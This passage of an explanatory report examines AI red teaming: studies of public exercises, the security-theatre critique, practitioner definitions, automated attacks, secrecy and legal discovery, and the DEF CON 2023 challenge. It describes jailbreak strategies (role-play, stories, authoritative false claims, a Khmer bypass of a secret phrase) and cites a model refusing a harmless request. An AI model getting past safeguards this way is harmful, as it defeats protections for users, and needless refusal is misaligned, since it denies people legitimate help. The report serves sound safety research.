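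The public descriptions used the term "red teaming" for testing that involved very different amounts of effort. In two cases, testing continued for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and people at live events had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and those at live events did only one. Specialists generally had more time and sometimes received models without safeguards.

Developers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. In one, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks by its crowdworkers. Some developers held back examples because they considered the findings too sensitive. None disclosed the full cost of the work, which makes it hard for an outside group to judge whether it could afford to do the same.

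All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Developers instead proposed or made changes, often giving too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the changes had worked. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to sell the product. An external team might recommend it but usually cannot make the company follow the recommendation.

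The result proves less than it seems to. At least two of the six exercises had no imminent release to stop, because the models at DEF CON were already public and Anthropic describes its early work with crowdworkers as pure research, done before it had released Claude. A developer may also fix a problem before launch, which is what red teaming is supposed to achieve. It is more telling that outsiders could not check the repairs.

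Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by how the researchers attacked a model and the kind of risk they studied. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about whether the output is harmful, as with some hate speech. They use "consentive" for risks they think everybody would reject in any context, such as leaking private information.

| Approach | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
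|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write prompts and check replies by hand | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| People use AI to write prompts or find errors | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A program keeps altering a prompt until the model fails | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| An attack aims at one part of the system or its training | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, which involve output that may be acceptable in some settings. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort on such output, and they warn that attempts to prevent it can make models refuse harmless requests. One study they cite found that a model would not explain how to buy a can of coke.

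The survey's two categories are less reliable than its numbers make them seem. It classes material for phishing, the false emails that trick people into giving up passwords, as unacceptable in any situation, yet the hospital's own cyber red team needs a convincing false email to test its receptionists. People can agree that phishing is harmful and still disagree about who may ask for help with it. The survey still shows that researchers meant very different activities by "red teaming". Some assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with a model's training data.

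### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues say that publicly using red teaming as an answer to every worry about a model comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They do not apply the term to all AI red teaming, and they accept that companies may red team effectively in private.

Any one red-teaming exercise examines a limited set of risks, which depends partly on who the testers are. A team that spends a month looking for hate speech learns little about whether the model will write a phishing email. Since no standard requires a company to disclose what the team tried, how long it had or what it left out, a company can say it has red-teamed a model after almost any kind of testing. If nobody outside the company can see what it fixed, red teaming may become a stamp of approval.

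Companies gave this argument some support in their comments to NIST, which Feffer and colleagues analysed. Google complained that people used red teaming as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety test. It also wanted NIST to recommend external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining how to judge feasibility. If the developer alone decides when external red teaming is feasible, it can keep outsiders away from the models that most need checking. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked for independent red teams.

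However, the same study found that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Developers had already run other tests, such as standard questions and automated measures of offensive language, but people who were free to try something unusual still found faults. Feffer and colleagues conclude that companies should keep red teaming, but more systematically and alongside other evaluations.

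This finding is limited because Feffer and colleagues could study only published exercises, and companies have little reason to publicise one in which testers found nothing. The finding is still enough to reject the view that red teaming is merely for show.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different uses of the results. A red team that gets the hospital's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose has proved that the chatbot can do so. NVIDIA likewise says that a failure that happens once is possible. A team that finds nothing has proved much less, since it may have lacked time, skill or the right idea. Companies and governments come close to security theatre when they cite red teaming mainly as evidence that a system has no faults.

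A short public statement would solve much of the problem. Feffer and colleagues ask for reports that state at least the resources a team used, whether it met its stated goals, what the company did about the findings and which other tests it ran. Ahmad and colleagues list similar details that developers "might choose to disclose", and OpenAI has voluntarily included some of them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

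### What has changed since the study

What companies test has changed more clearly than how they define red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that systems able to use tools and act for their users had opened new routes of attack. By that autumn, NVIDIA's AI Red Team was publishing work on the dangers of letting AI agents run code and on attacks against AI programming tools. If an agent managed a hospital's appointments, a red team would need to check which records it changed and which appointments it cancelled, as well as what it wrote.

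System cards had also already extended the term to experts' judgements of a model's competence. In Ahmad and colleagues' account of the card for OpenAI's o1 models, scientists assessed how well the models could plan biological experiments and where they fell short on laboratory safety. Such an assessment can reveal a danger without anyone defeating a safeguard. Both this kind of assessment and an attack on a programming tool now count as red teaming, though they have little in common.

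In February 2025 NVIDIA said that its red teams' work was a critical part of its decisions on whether to release models, and that it postpones a release when a model falls short of expectations. This goes further than anything in the six cases, so the finding about releases also needs an update. But NVIDIA did not name a model it had held back or state how bad a result would have to be to delay a release. A postponement also differs from a decision against release, since the company expects to launch the model once it has improved.

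Delayed and shelved releases are weaker evidence than they appear that red teaming affects company decisions. A company may hold back a model because of a benchmark score, an accident during training or a commercial problem, and describe the reason only as safety testing. Outsiders can credit the red team only if they know what it found and whether that changed the decision.

The most helpful change would be for companies to decide before testing how they will act on the results. Anthropic recommended in 2024 that policymakers encourage developers to tie red teaming to clear conditions for releasing a model or continuing to scale it up. If a supplier promised not to sell the hospital a chatbot that gave a dangerous dose in more than one of 1,000 realistic conversations, a red team's result could stop the sale. Without such a promise, the supplier can decide that the same result is good enough.

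## Whether practitioners share a definition distinct from prompt engineering

Companies define red teaming differently, but practitioners might still agree on what it is. If they do, a regulator faced with a vague definition could rely on what red teamers ordinarily mean by the term. The hardest activity to separate from red teaming is prompt engineering, which means writing and revising inputs to a language model to get the output one wants. The two can look the same to an observer. A hospital clerk may reword a request five times until the letter assistant produces a clear summary, and a tester may do the same until a chatbot writes a sick note in a doctor's name.

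### What early practitioners called it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any company had a formal red team for such models. They first approached the people who posted most about the subject online, then asked them to suggest others. The group included professors, a penetration tester, a "staff prompt engineer", an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

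The interviewers asked participants what they called the activity, and many gave more than one name. Six said prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection, three gaming, three hacking, two jailbreaking and two the exploitation of models. Participants also gave at least 18 other terms, including "input testing", "fairness evaluation", "alchemy" and "spellcasting", and one person answered with a picture.

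Prompt engineering was the most common name for the activity, but only six of the 28 interviewees used it. These numbers are weak evidence about practitioners in general, and Inie and colleagues did not intend them as a poll. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an account of an activity from what people tell them about it. They chose the name "red teaming" themselves, after the interviews, because they thought it fitted five features of the activity.

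| Feature | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Limit-seeking | They tried to get past a model's restrictions, and most often spoke of the model as a kind of fortress |
| Non-malicious | They said they had no wish to break the law or do harm |
| Manual | They wrote prompts by hand |
| A team effort | They borrowed and adapted one another's prompts, usually without belonging to a formal team |
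| An "alchemist mindset" | They mixed ideas together to see what happened, often without knowing why something worked |

The last feature helps explain why the researchers rejected the most popular name, "prompt engineering". "Engineering" suggests planning and leaves out the attempt to defeat a model's limits. One participant compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Another liked to call prompts "spells", partly because the joke reminded him how little he understood about the models.

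The paper also gives a working definition of red teaming as the semi-structured use of various techniques to produce adversarial content, and the sharing of the results to help developers and inform the public. Unlike the list, this definition requires sharing but not manual work. Even "semi-structured" overstates how systematically most participants worked. Most had no system for recording their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should. The work of some participants behind this definition might not have met the one in Biden's order, which required a "structured testing effort".

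### A test based on what the creators wanted

One participant, P28, drew a simpler distinction. Prompt engineers try to get a model to do what they want, while red teamers try to get it to do something they want that its creators did not want. By this distinction, the clerk and the tester are doing different activities even if they use identical techniques, because their goals differ.

The test needs two small changes. It must be based on what the creators want from the model in normal use, because a company that hires red teamers wants them to succeed. "Creators" must also include anyone who builds a product on the model. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* reproduces an example from OpenAI in which a maths tutor has instructions to give a pupil hints but no answers. A pupil who persuades it to solve the problem has made it do something the tutor's developer does not want, although OpenAI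 presumably does not mind its model solving equations.

Some cases are difficult even with these repairs. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a nurse poisons a patient, and the chatbot refuses. She explains that the book is for adults, promises to leave out the dose, and gets her scene. If the developer's policy allows crime fiction, the refusal was a mistake and she got something the developer was willing to provide. Under P28's test this is prompt engineering, which seems right, but she also jailbroke the model, because she got past a refusal it had learned in training.

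If the policy forbids such scenes, she counts as a red teamer under the test. That seems wrong, because she wants a chapter and has no interest in how the model fails. A person can jailbreak a model for any reason, but red teaming also requires the aim of finding something out.

Testers who look for accidental errors raise the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists pose as tired parents and ask muddled questions until the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. They don't want bad advice the way the novelist wants her scene, but they do want to find out whether the chatbot can give it, so the test should cover them. In 2023 the public contest Adversarial Nibbler asked people to find innocent-looking prompts that produced harmful pictures, and a prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes. Anyone might have typed that prompt without meaning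 harm, but the contestants were red teaming because they were searching for failures. The pharmacists' original list of 200 fixed questions is a less clear case, since they hoped to catch errors but did nothing to make one more likely.

A program that rewrites a prompt until its attack on a chatbot succeeds has no aim of its own, so the test has to apply to the person who runs it. An engineer who uses the program to find weaknesses has the same aim as a tester who types prompts by hand, so it would be odd to say that only the tester is red teaming.

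A fraudster who gets the chatbot to write fake hospital bills passes P28's test, and only the requirement that red teaming be non-malicious excludes him. Inie and colleagues treat that requirement as essential because a red team has always worked for the same side as the defenders. The interviews are weaker evidence for it. Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their methods openly, and they accept that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Their study would have missed most criminals, so it cannot show that people who attack models generally mean well. The absence of malice is better treated as a condition carried over from the older meaning of the term.

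Cyber red teaming excludes criminals more reliably by requiring the target's permission, such as a contract. Most of the 28 participants attacked models in their own time, however, so requiring the developer's permission would probably exclude many of the people who made the practice popular. It may be more practical to distinguish red teamers by what they do with a failure. They report it to people who can fix it or need to know about it, whereas a fraudster exploits it and a novelist just keeps the scene the model wrote.

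Three of the five features don't belong in a definition. The attack program shows that the work need not be manual. It doesn't have to be a team effort either, because a researcher who tests a model alone and writes to the developer is surely red teaming. In the interviews, "team" meant a loose online community, and one participant thought at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active in it. The alchemist mindset describes how the work felt when few people knew why any attack succeeded, but a specialist who understands a weakness and exploits it methodically is also a red teamer.

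The search for limits and the absence of malice still apply, but only if "limits" include both the rules a model is supposed to obey and the point at which it stops giving sound advice.

### What later interviews found

In later studies, researchers talked to people who already had some connection with work called red teaming. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, researchers from Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, including the one at DEF CON. Many of the interviews took place in the second half of 2023, by which time interactive prompting was the most common form of the work.

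People with experience of older kinds of red teaming often objected to the label. One of them, called Will in the study, said that much of the work was scanning for ordinary problems that developers should have dealt with before release. He thought a red team should look for what an organisation had not considered. By his standard, the pharmacists' dose check and running a list of known jailbreaks against the hospital's chatbot are both quality control. An expert on AI governance, called Zhì, argued that developers were using people with no training in red teaming or war games, and that nobody was asking whether their results were valid.

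The researchers describe such arguments as "boundary-work", a sociologist's term for how members of a profession distinguish their work from similar activities. These arguments usually involve professional interests as well as accuracy. If a security specialist convinces the hospital that prompting is not real red teaming, the hospital also has a reason to hire a security specialist. Will's objection may still be correct, and he did not claim to have the final answer, since he also said that the definition was "being discovered".

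Other practitioners were more permissive but did not agree with one another. Emily, who worked on AI safety at a company, defined red teaming as an often interactive attempt to find failures, meaning cases where a person would say that "this shouldn't have happened". Paras said that red teamers act like adversarial users. Sam disliked using the term for tests of harmful content because it cast his company's own users as the enemy, which is a reasonable worry when the user means no harm, such as a parent asking about painkillers.

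Ryan, a security practitioner, would first ask who made a model, what it would connect to and whether someone could swap it for another on a public website. If the hospital hired both Emily and Ryan to red-team its letter assistant, neither report would be a good substitute for the other. Emily's might contain a set of bad summaries, and Ryan's a list of people who could tamper with the software.

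OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2023. According to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, OpenAI called for clearer terminology in the GPT-4 system card but, for simplicity, used "red teamers" for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red teaming.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Two of them worked for outside contractors and described simulated hacking. One said the job was to imitate hostile hackers and find problems in networks or systems. The other said his team had got into the system behind an AI weather forecaster and paused its sensors. Managers then ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win.

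Staff at technology companies tended to describe red teaming as evaluating how a system responds. One of them, P9, said he was not there just to attack or steal information but to "test the systems and users". This contrast with the contractors rests on very few people. P9 also described a working day that included simulated attacks, after which he analysed the responses, wrote a report and suggested improvements. He seems to have done much of what the contractors did, along with some work that traditionally belongs to a blue team. Ren and colleagues found the same mixture at several organisations, where one person might attack a product and later help to fix it.

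Some of the work hardly resembled an attack. A tester at a social media company was responsible for a list of keywords that an AI commenting system was supposed to avoid, and his team's discussions did not go beyond the assigned lists. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. He was at least trying to provoke a failure, though someone else had already decided what could count as one. He compared the job to content moderation.

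The researchers had to set their own boundary, and they excluded two people who did red teaming on AI systems in textile factories because their tests concerned faulty cloth, not harm to users. That was sensible for a study of harmful content, but it means that some people used the name for work too different to include.

These studies can't show whether "red teaming" has replaced "prompt engineering" as the usual name. Ren and colleagues screened for people involved in red teaming, and the Data & Society researchers recruited from red-teaming practitioners and events. People recruited this way will mostly accept the term. To measure a change since 2023, researchers would have to leave the term out when recruiting people who attack models, then ask them the original question again.

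*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a further division among 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. Some framed red teaming as exploration and others as classification, depending on their academic background. An explorer might talk to the hospital's chatbot for an hour and follow up anything strange. A classifier might first list the possible harms, such as wrong doses and leaked records, then write prompts for each one and label the replies. The explorer is more likely to find an unexpected problem, while the classifier can say more clearly what the test covered.

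The datasets define harm in different ways. In a comparison by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one well-known dataset relies on what people judged harmful, another on whether a reply breaks the model's safety constraints, and a third on a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A reply could therefore count as a failure in one dataset and not in another. The people who disagree here all work with prompts, so settling their argument with the security specialists would not resolve this disagreement.

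### Manual and automated work

One of the 28 early participants used "AI red teaming" specifically for the manual process. Inie and colleagues knew that automated attacks existed but chose to study people who wrote prompts by hand, so their word "manual" reflects that choice as much as anything they discovered.

Published work has since shifted toward automation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated. Feffer also led the 2024 study of six public cases. The new figures describe publications rather than working teams, and academics can publish a new attack program more easily than the results of a week of manual testing. Still, a definition limited to manual work would contradict how most of this literature uses the term.

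The testers in China were less impressed by automation. Eleven of the 15 whom Ren and colleagues asked about it had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. One said that some harmful content takes human thinking to detect. Another wanted to flood a system with convincing misinformation but could not find enough of it online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each false story in many versions. His whole team then adopted the technique. Neither "manual" nor "automated" describes it well, because a person chose the attack and a model produced most of the material.

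Majumdar and colleagues, two of whom belong to ARVA, argue that testers could structure and automate much of what they now call red teaming. They think true red teaming is different because it needs the alchemist mindset. They are right that nobody should pay an expert to retry old jailbreaks on each new version of a chatbot. But if red teaming means only the work that programs cannot do, the term will cover less as programs improve.

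Red teaming differs from a benchmark in that the search adapts to what it finds, and this distinction is more useful than whether a person or a program does the testing. A person who reads 500 prompts from a list doesn't adapt. A method called PAIR has one language model attack another and revise its prompts over several rounds, which is much closer to what a skilled human tester does. The human may notice a failure that the program wasn't set up to look for, which is a good reason to use both.

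### Signs of a profession

Occupations often arrive at a shared definition of their work through common reference books, qualifications and job descriptions. AI red teaming has the beginnings of all three. The best-established reference is MITRE ATLAS, which Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, released with 11 other organisations in October 2020. It catalogues the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, based on real attacks and red-team demonstrations, and gives testers common names for them.

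However, ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and many AI red teamers also look for failures that involve no attacker. Such a catalogue would include the hidden instruction in the hospital's referral letter but not a parent's honest question about painkillers.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten leading vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, including prompt injection, poisoned training data and the disclosure of sensitive information. Inie and colleagues report that the contributors had to discuss what a vulnerability was in a language model before the community could choose ten. In January 2025 OWASP also published a guide to red teaming generative AI, which covers the surrounding system as well as the model. Such a guide can give security teams a common starting point, but nobody has to follow it to call an exercise red teaming.

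Training companies sell certificates in AI red teaming, but no licensing body decides who may use the title. Certificates would be good evidence of a shared definition if different issuers tested the same skills, but that seems unlikely while practitioners disagree about which skills matter. The people in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* wanted three kinds of expertise: knowledge of how AI systems work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of what particular groups of people find harmful. A single exam could hardly test all three. A hospital red teaming a model would need a pharmacist who can recognise a wrong dose, even if she couldn't pass the section on prompt injection.

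Red teamers' jobs vary as much as their skills. Gillespie and colleagues describe salaried teams at large companies, employees who take on red teaming alongside other duties, specialist firms, crowdworkers at outside vendors, and volunteers. Some invited experts receive prestige or credits for using a company's models instead of money. Full-time staff usually understand the technology but may have little training in law, ethics or languages, and their employers may not reward them for acquiring it.

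More than half of the participants in the study by Ren and colleagues had been red teaming for less than a year. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. A woman at an e-commerce company said managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they thought women were less likely to leave. These employers seem to have regarded red teaming as low-status work rather than a specialism with entry requirements.

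There are some signs of a professional community. Inie and colleagues mention a private Slack group that admitted only professional red teamers, from any employer. They also quote a member of a professional team who had started with a formal academic framework. When the team moved on to text-generating systems, it started over and copied what people on Twitter were doing. In this case the professionals learned from the hobbyists, which makes it harder to define red teaming by who does it.

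### How instructions change the findings

Even if everyone accepted the same definition, two red teams could produce very different results from the same model. Feffer and colleagues' review identified 13 ways in which exercises and their instructions varied. Some testers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while others were given a single risk divided into categories. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Human testers were often given a list of things they must not do, whereas automated attackers were often told that no ethical limits applied to them.

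The researchers then tested how much the wording mattered. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers in real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the instructions might mention physical harm in general, loss of life, or the manufacture of a particular poison. The same model followed each version to write 100 attacks, refined them with PAIR and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

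| What varied in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / at a medium level / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long instructions | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without one | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The differences are not huge, but they come from wording alone, since the attacker and the method were held constant. Changing the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. The harm the organisers told the attacker to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as the model it attacked. Against one well-guarded model, about 14 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent when they named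 the poison, probably because the specific request was easier for the model to recognise and refuse.

The result for definitions counts against the idea that clearer definitions make red teaming more effective. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an explicit definition of harm may trigger refusals, while an example gives the attacker something to imitate. This evidence is weaker than the rest because examples and definitions varied only between the five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could explain the result. Definitions also have uses besides raising the number of successful attacks, such as helping two judges agree on what counts as harmful.

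The attackers were language models, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to people. A pharmacist might ignore poor instructions and rely on her experience, or she might follow the examples closely to do the job properly. The broad conclusion still seems safe, since the human exercises in the earlier review by Feffer's group also depended heavily on what the organisers asked for. A red team that finds few cases of psychological harm may have had instructions that led it to look for other harms. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish their instructions with their results, or at least to describe them where the exact text would help an attacker.

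### Core, boundary and method

Practitioners share a core idea of red teaming. Most of the people in these studies deliberately look for ways an AI system can fail, so that somebody can learn from the failure. This is enough to distinguish red teaming from prompt engineering. The clerk has finished when the letter assistant gives her a good summary, but a tester who gets a good summary learns only that this attempt to make the assistant fail did not work. The two activities overlap because anyone who tests a language model needs some skill with prompts. Neither includes the other, since Ryan could discover, without typing a prompt, that outsiders can replace the hospital's model.

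The evidence for this core is fairly good. The same core appears among hobbyists in 2022, practitioners in 2023 and, later, testers in China, though their employers and products were very different. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers in each case looked for people who attacked or tested models, and the staff who checked lists of forbidden words fit the core poorly.

Practitioners do not agree on what counts as red teaming. They disagree about whether a red teamer must imitate an attacker, whether ordinary mistakes count, and where quality control ends. Better communication alone is unlikely to settle this. Will's strict view would protect the meaning that security teams rely on, but the hospital would need another name for its search for dangerous advice. Emily's view covers that search but makes it harder to say which tests are not red teaming. Opinions show no sign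 of converging in the 2026 interviews with dataset builders.

Practitioners also lack a shared method, although they share many techniques. Inie and colleagues sorted the participants' attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which testers freely copy from one another. A method would also cover which techniques to try, how long to continue, what counts as a failure and what to write down, but practitioners decide these differently from one exercise to the next. If the hospital orders "red teaming" from a supplier, it can expect the supplier to look for failures, but it will have to specify everything else it wants in the contract, including the testers' instructions.

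## Why red teaming is done behind closed doors

A hospital that pays for a red-team exercise can require in the contract that it see everything the testers did. Patients, researchers and other hospitals have no such contract, so they learn only what the hospital or its supplier chooses to publish, which is usually little. Companies have both good and bad reasons for publishing so little, and the good reason a company gives in public may not be its real one.

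### Reasons to keep results private

The best reason for secrecy is that a finding may help an attacker. If testers discover a request that gets a hospital's chatbot to write sick notes, anybody who reads it can use it until the supplier fixes the fault. A software company can often fix a vulnerability and then publish the details, but AI developers can rarely rule out a jailbreak for good, so there may never be a safe time to publish one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the risk of helping malicious actors as a reason not to share all of the company's safety work. CSET (2025) accepts that companies also take a security risk when they reveal how they look for weaknesses.

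Testers often see a model before the public does, and competitors could learn from a leak what it can do and how its developer built it. Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company normally withholds the design of its models even from outside evaluators who work in its offices, because they may also work for other companies. Once a company releases a model, the public can see much of what it does, so commercial secrecy becomes a weaker reason for hiding test results, though it remains a good reason for hiding the design.

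Outside testers often sign non-disclosure agreements. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, agreed to a condition of this kind for its work at OpenAI. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A company asks for such a contract to protect something else, so the contract alone doesn't justify secrecy. It can also keep testers quiet long after the need for that protection has passed.

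The evidence that companies keep red teaming private to protect their reputations is indirect, because companies do not announce this motive. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event released conversations without saying which company's model had produced them. NIST calls the systems in its ARIA results Application A, B and C. Removing a company's name does not hide a working attack from readers, but it does spare the company bad publicity. The DEF CON organisers may instead have wanted to avoid an unfair ranking, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Even so, they could have published the names with a warning.

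### Test records in a lawsuit

Companies also worry that a red team's findings could be used against them in court. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Suppose the hospital's red team reports in March that the chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose for a small child. The hospital leaves the chatbot running, and in June a child falls ill. The parents' lawyer can ask for the March report, which shows that the hospital knew about the problem.

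TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports on a discussion of this problem by lawyers and security specialists at the RSAC 2026 conference. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, said that test records could be open to discovery. He was most concerned about findings that a company decides not to fix, since one could become a "smoking gun" in a later case.

Attorney-client privilege may keep some of this material out of court. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Boyle warned that copying a lawyer into an email isn't enough. David Patariu, an attorney, said that a company can't let its engineers test a product and claim privilege afterwards, because the company would seem to be trying to hide the documents. In-house testers can't claim privilege on their own, and the claim will fail first on messages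 that no lawyer sent or received. Patariu advised companies to consult a lawyer before testing begins.

The hospital would therefore have a stronger claim to privilege if its lawyer had requested the test because she needed the results to advise on its liability, and if the testers had reported to her. Even then, privilege would protect the communications but not the facts in them. The parents' lawyer might be unable to read the report, but could still ask the pharmacists under oath whether they knew about the wrong doses. The panel gave practical advice and did not survey court decisions, so it remains uncertain how judges will treat a red team's prompts and logs.

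The same records can protect a company that acted on them. Patariu expects regulators and boards to say "show me the documentation", and he thinks a company with only scattered notes and vague memories of testing will look careless. If the hospital had corrected the dose in April, it would want the court to see the March report. But it generally couldn't use the favourable parts in its defence and keep the rest privileged. A company that uses the Texas defence for violations it found by testing also has to reveal the test.

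Legal exposure therefore gives a careful company a reason to keep good records but not publish them, while a less careful one may prefer to write little down. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". The incidents were not red-team findings, but the suit is likely to make lawyers at other developers more nervous about what is in their own files.

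### What these reasons justify

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | When it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Working attacks, unfixed faults and dangerous answers | When a repair holds, which may be never |
| Unreleased model | The model's abilities, design and launch plans | At release, except for the design |
| Contract | What the parties agreed to protect | When the company gives permission |
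| Reputation | Nothing that users need to judge the product | It has little force to begin with |
| Legal exposure | Legal advice and the communications needed to get it | When the company relies on the test in its defence |

None of these reasons justifies hiding how many people tested a model, what they knew, how long they had and which version they used. If the hospital's supplier announced that two pharmacists and a security specialist had spent 80 hours testing the chatbot, nobody could use that information to attack the chatbot. A brief description of the test's scope would usually be just as harmless. But a company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit would want to hide these details if only one person had tested the model for an afternoon.

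Deciding whether to disclose untested risks is harder, because a list of them can tell an attacker where to look. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, shows how much a system's protections can vary between languages. Working in English, testers needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get past one system's protection of a secret phrase. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, they succeeded immediately by asking if it knew any special words. A developer that disclosed it had tested only in English would give attackers a reason to try other languages.

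The developer should usually give the warning anyway. Attackers can easily try another language themselves, while a clinic with Khmer-speaking patients may assume that a "red-teamed" product has been tested in Khmer. If the gap is dangerous enough to keep secret, the developer should test that language before selling the product. It could also delay the warning for a few weeks while it fixes the fault, as security researchers often do.

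### What secrecy costs

A hospital choosing between two suppliers can't tell whether "red-teamed" means that three employees tested the system for a day or that thirty specialists tested it for a month. CSET thinks it would be extremely valuable to be able to say that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another. At the December 2024 workshop its article is based on, participants from universities, government and business all wanted more openness.

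CSET suggests two ways to make results easier to compare. Testers could attack the model both with and without its safeguards to show how much difference the safeguards make. They could also measure how much they have to change a successful prompt before it works on a new version of the model. If changing three words is enough to bring the sick-note jailbreak back, the supplier's repair was weak. The supplier could publish this number, called the edit distance, without printing the prompt.

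Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking fixes. If a supplier says it has fixed a jailbreak but keeps the prompt private, researchers can only guess which prompt to test. The supplier could instead share the prompt with a trusted outsider, who would keep it private, repeat the attack and publish whether it still works.

Testers also learn less from one another. CSET says that the lack of insight into companies' red teaming holds back shared best practices. It contrasts AI with computer security, where public disclosure is essential to keeping software safe. For example, teams at two hospitals may each spend a week making the same mistakes while working out how to test a letter assistant. CSET would like NIST or a similar body to collect and publish good methods.

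When a government keeps its tests secret, companies outside the process have trouble preparing for them. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the White House framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that people could see and question it.

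### The public test at DEF CON

The largest early exception to this secrecy was the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House official's account, called it the first public assessment of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the challenge, and the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

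According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to complete as many as possible of 21 challenges, which appeared in random order. One challenge was to make a model get a sum wrong, and another was to make it insist that an invented place, such as a mountain range, was real. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describe a third, which was to make a model claim a qualification it did not have, such as a therapist's licence. Independent judges awarded the points, and the winner, a computer science student, scored 510.

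The participants held 17,469 conversations, averaging about nine messages each. The organisers published a transparency report in 2024, and its summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt engineering. People asked a model to play a role or write a story, or they asserted something false with authority until the model agreed.

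Users can do the last of these by accident. A mother who tells the hospital's chatbot that she knows a medicine is safe for toddlers may get agreement instead of a correction. The organisers concluded that the way people naturally talk to chatbots resembles hackers' social engineering. They also found that the models did not push users towards more extreme views. The models generally matched the harmfulness of what the user had written, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation down.

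The event showed that companies could let thousands of strangers attack their models and that organisers could share the conversations afterwards. The researchers could draw general lessons, but outsiders could not use the data to compare companies or check one company's fixes, because it lacked company names and the systems differed too much. The organisers describe the analysis as independent, but two of the report's five authors came from Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, and the organisers showed the report to their partners before publication.

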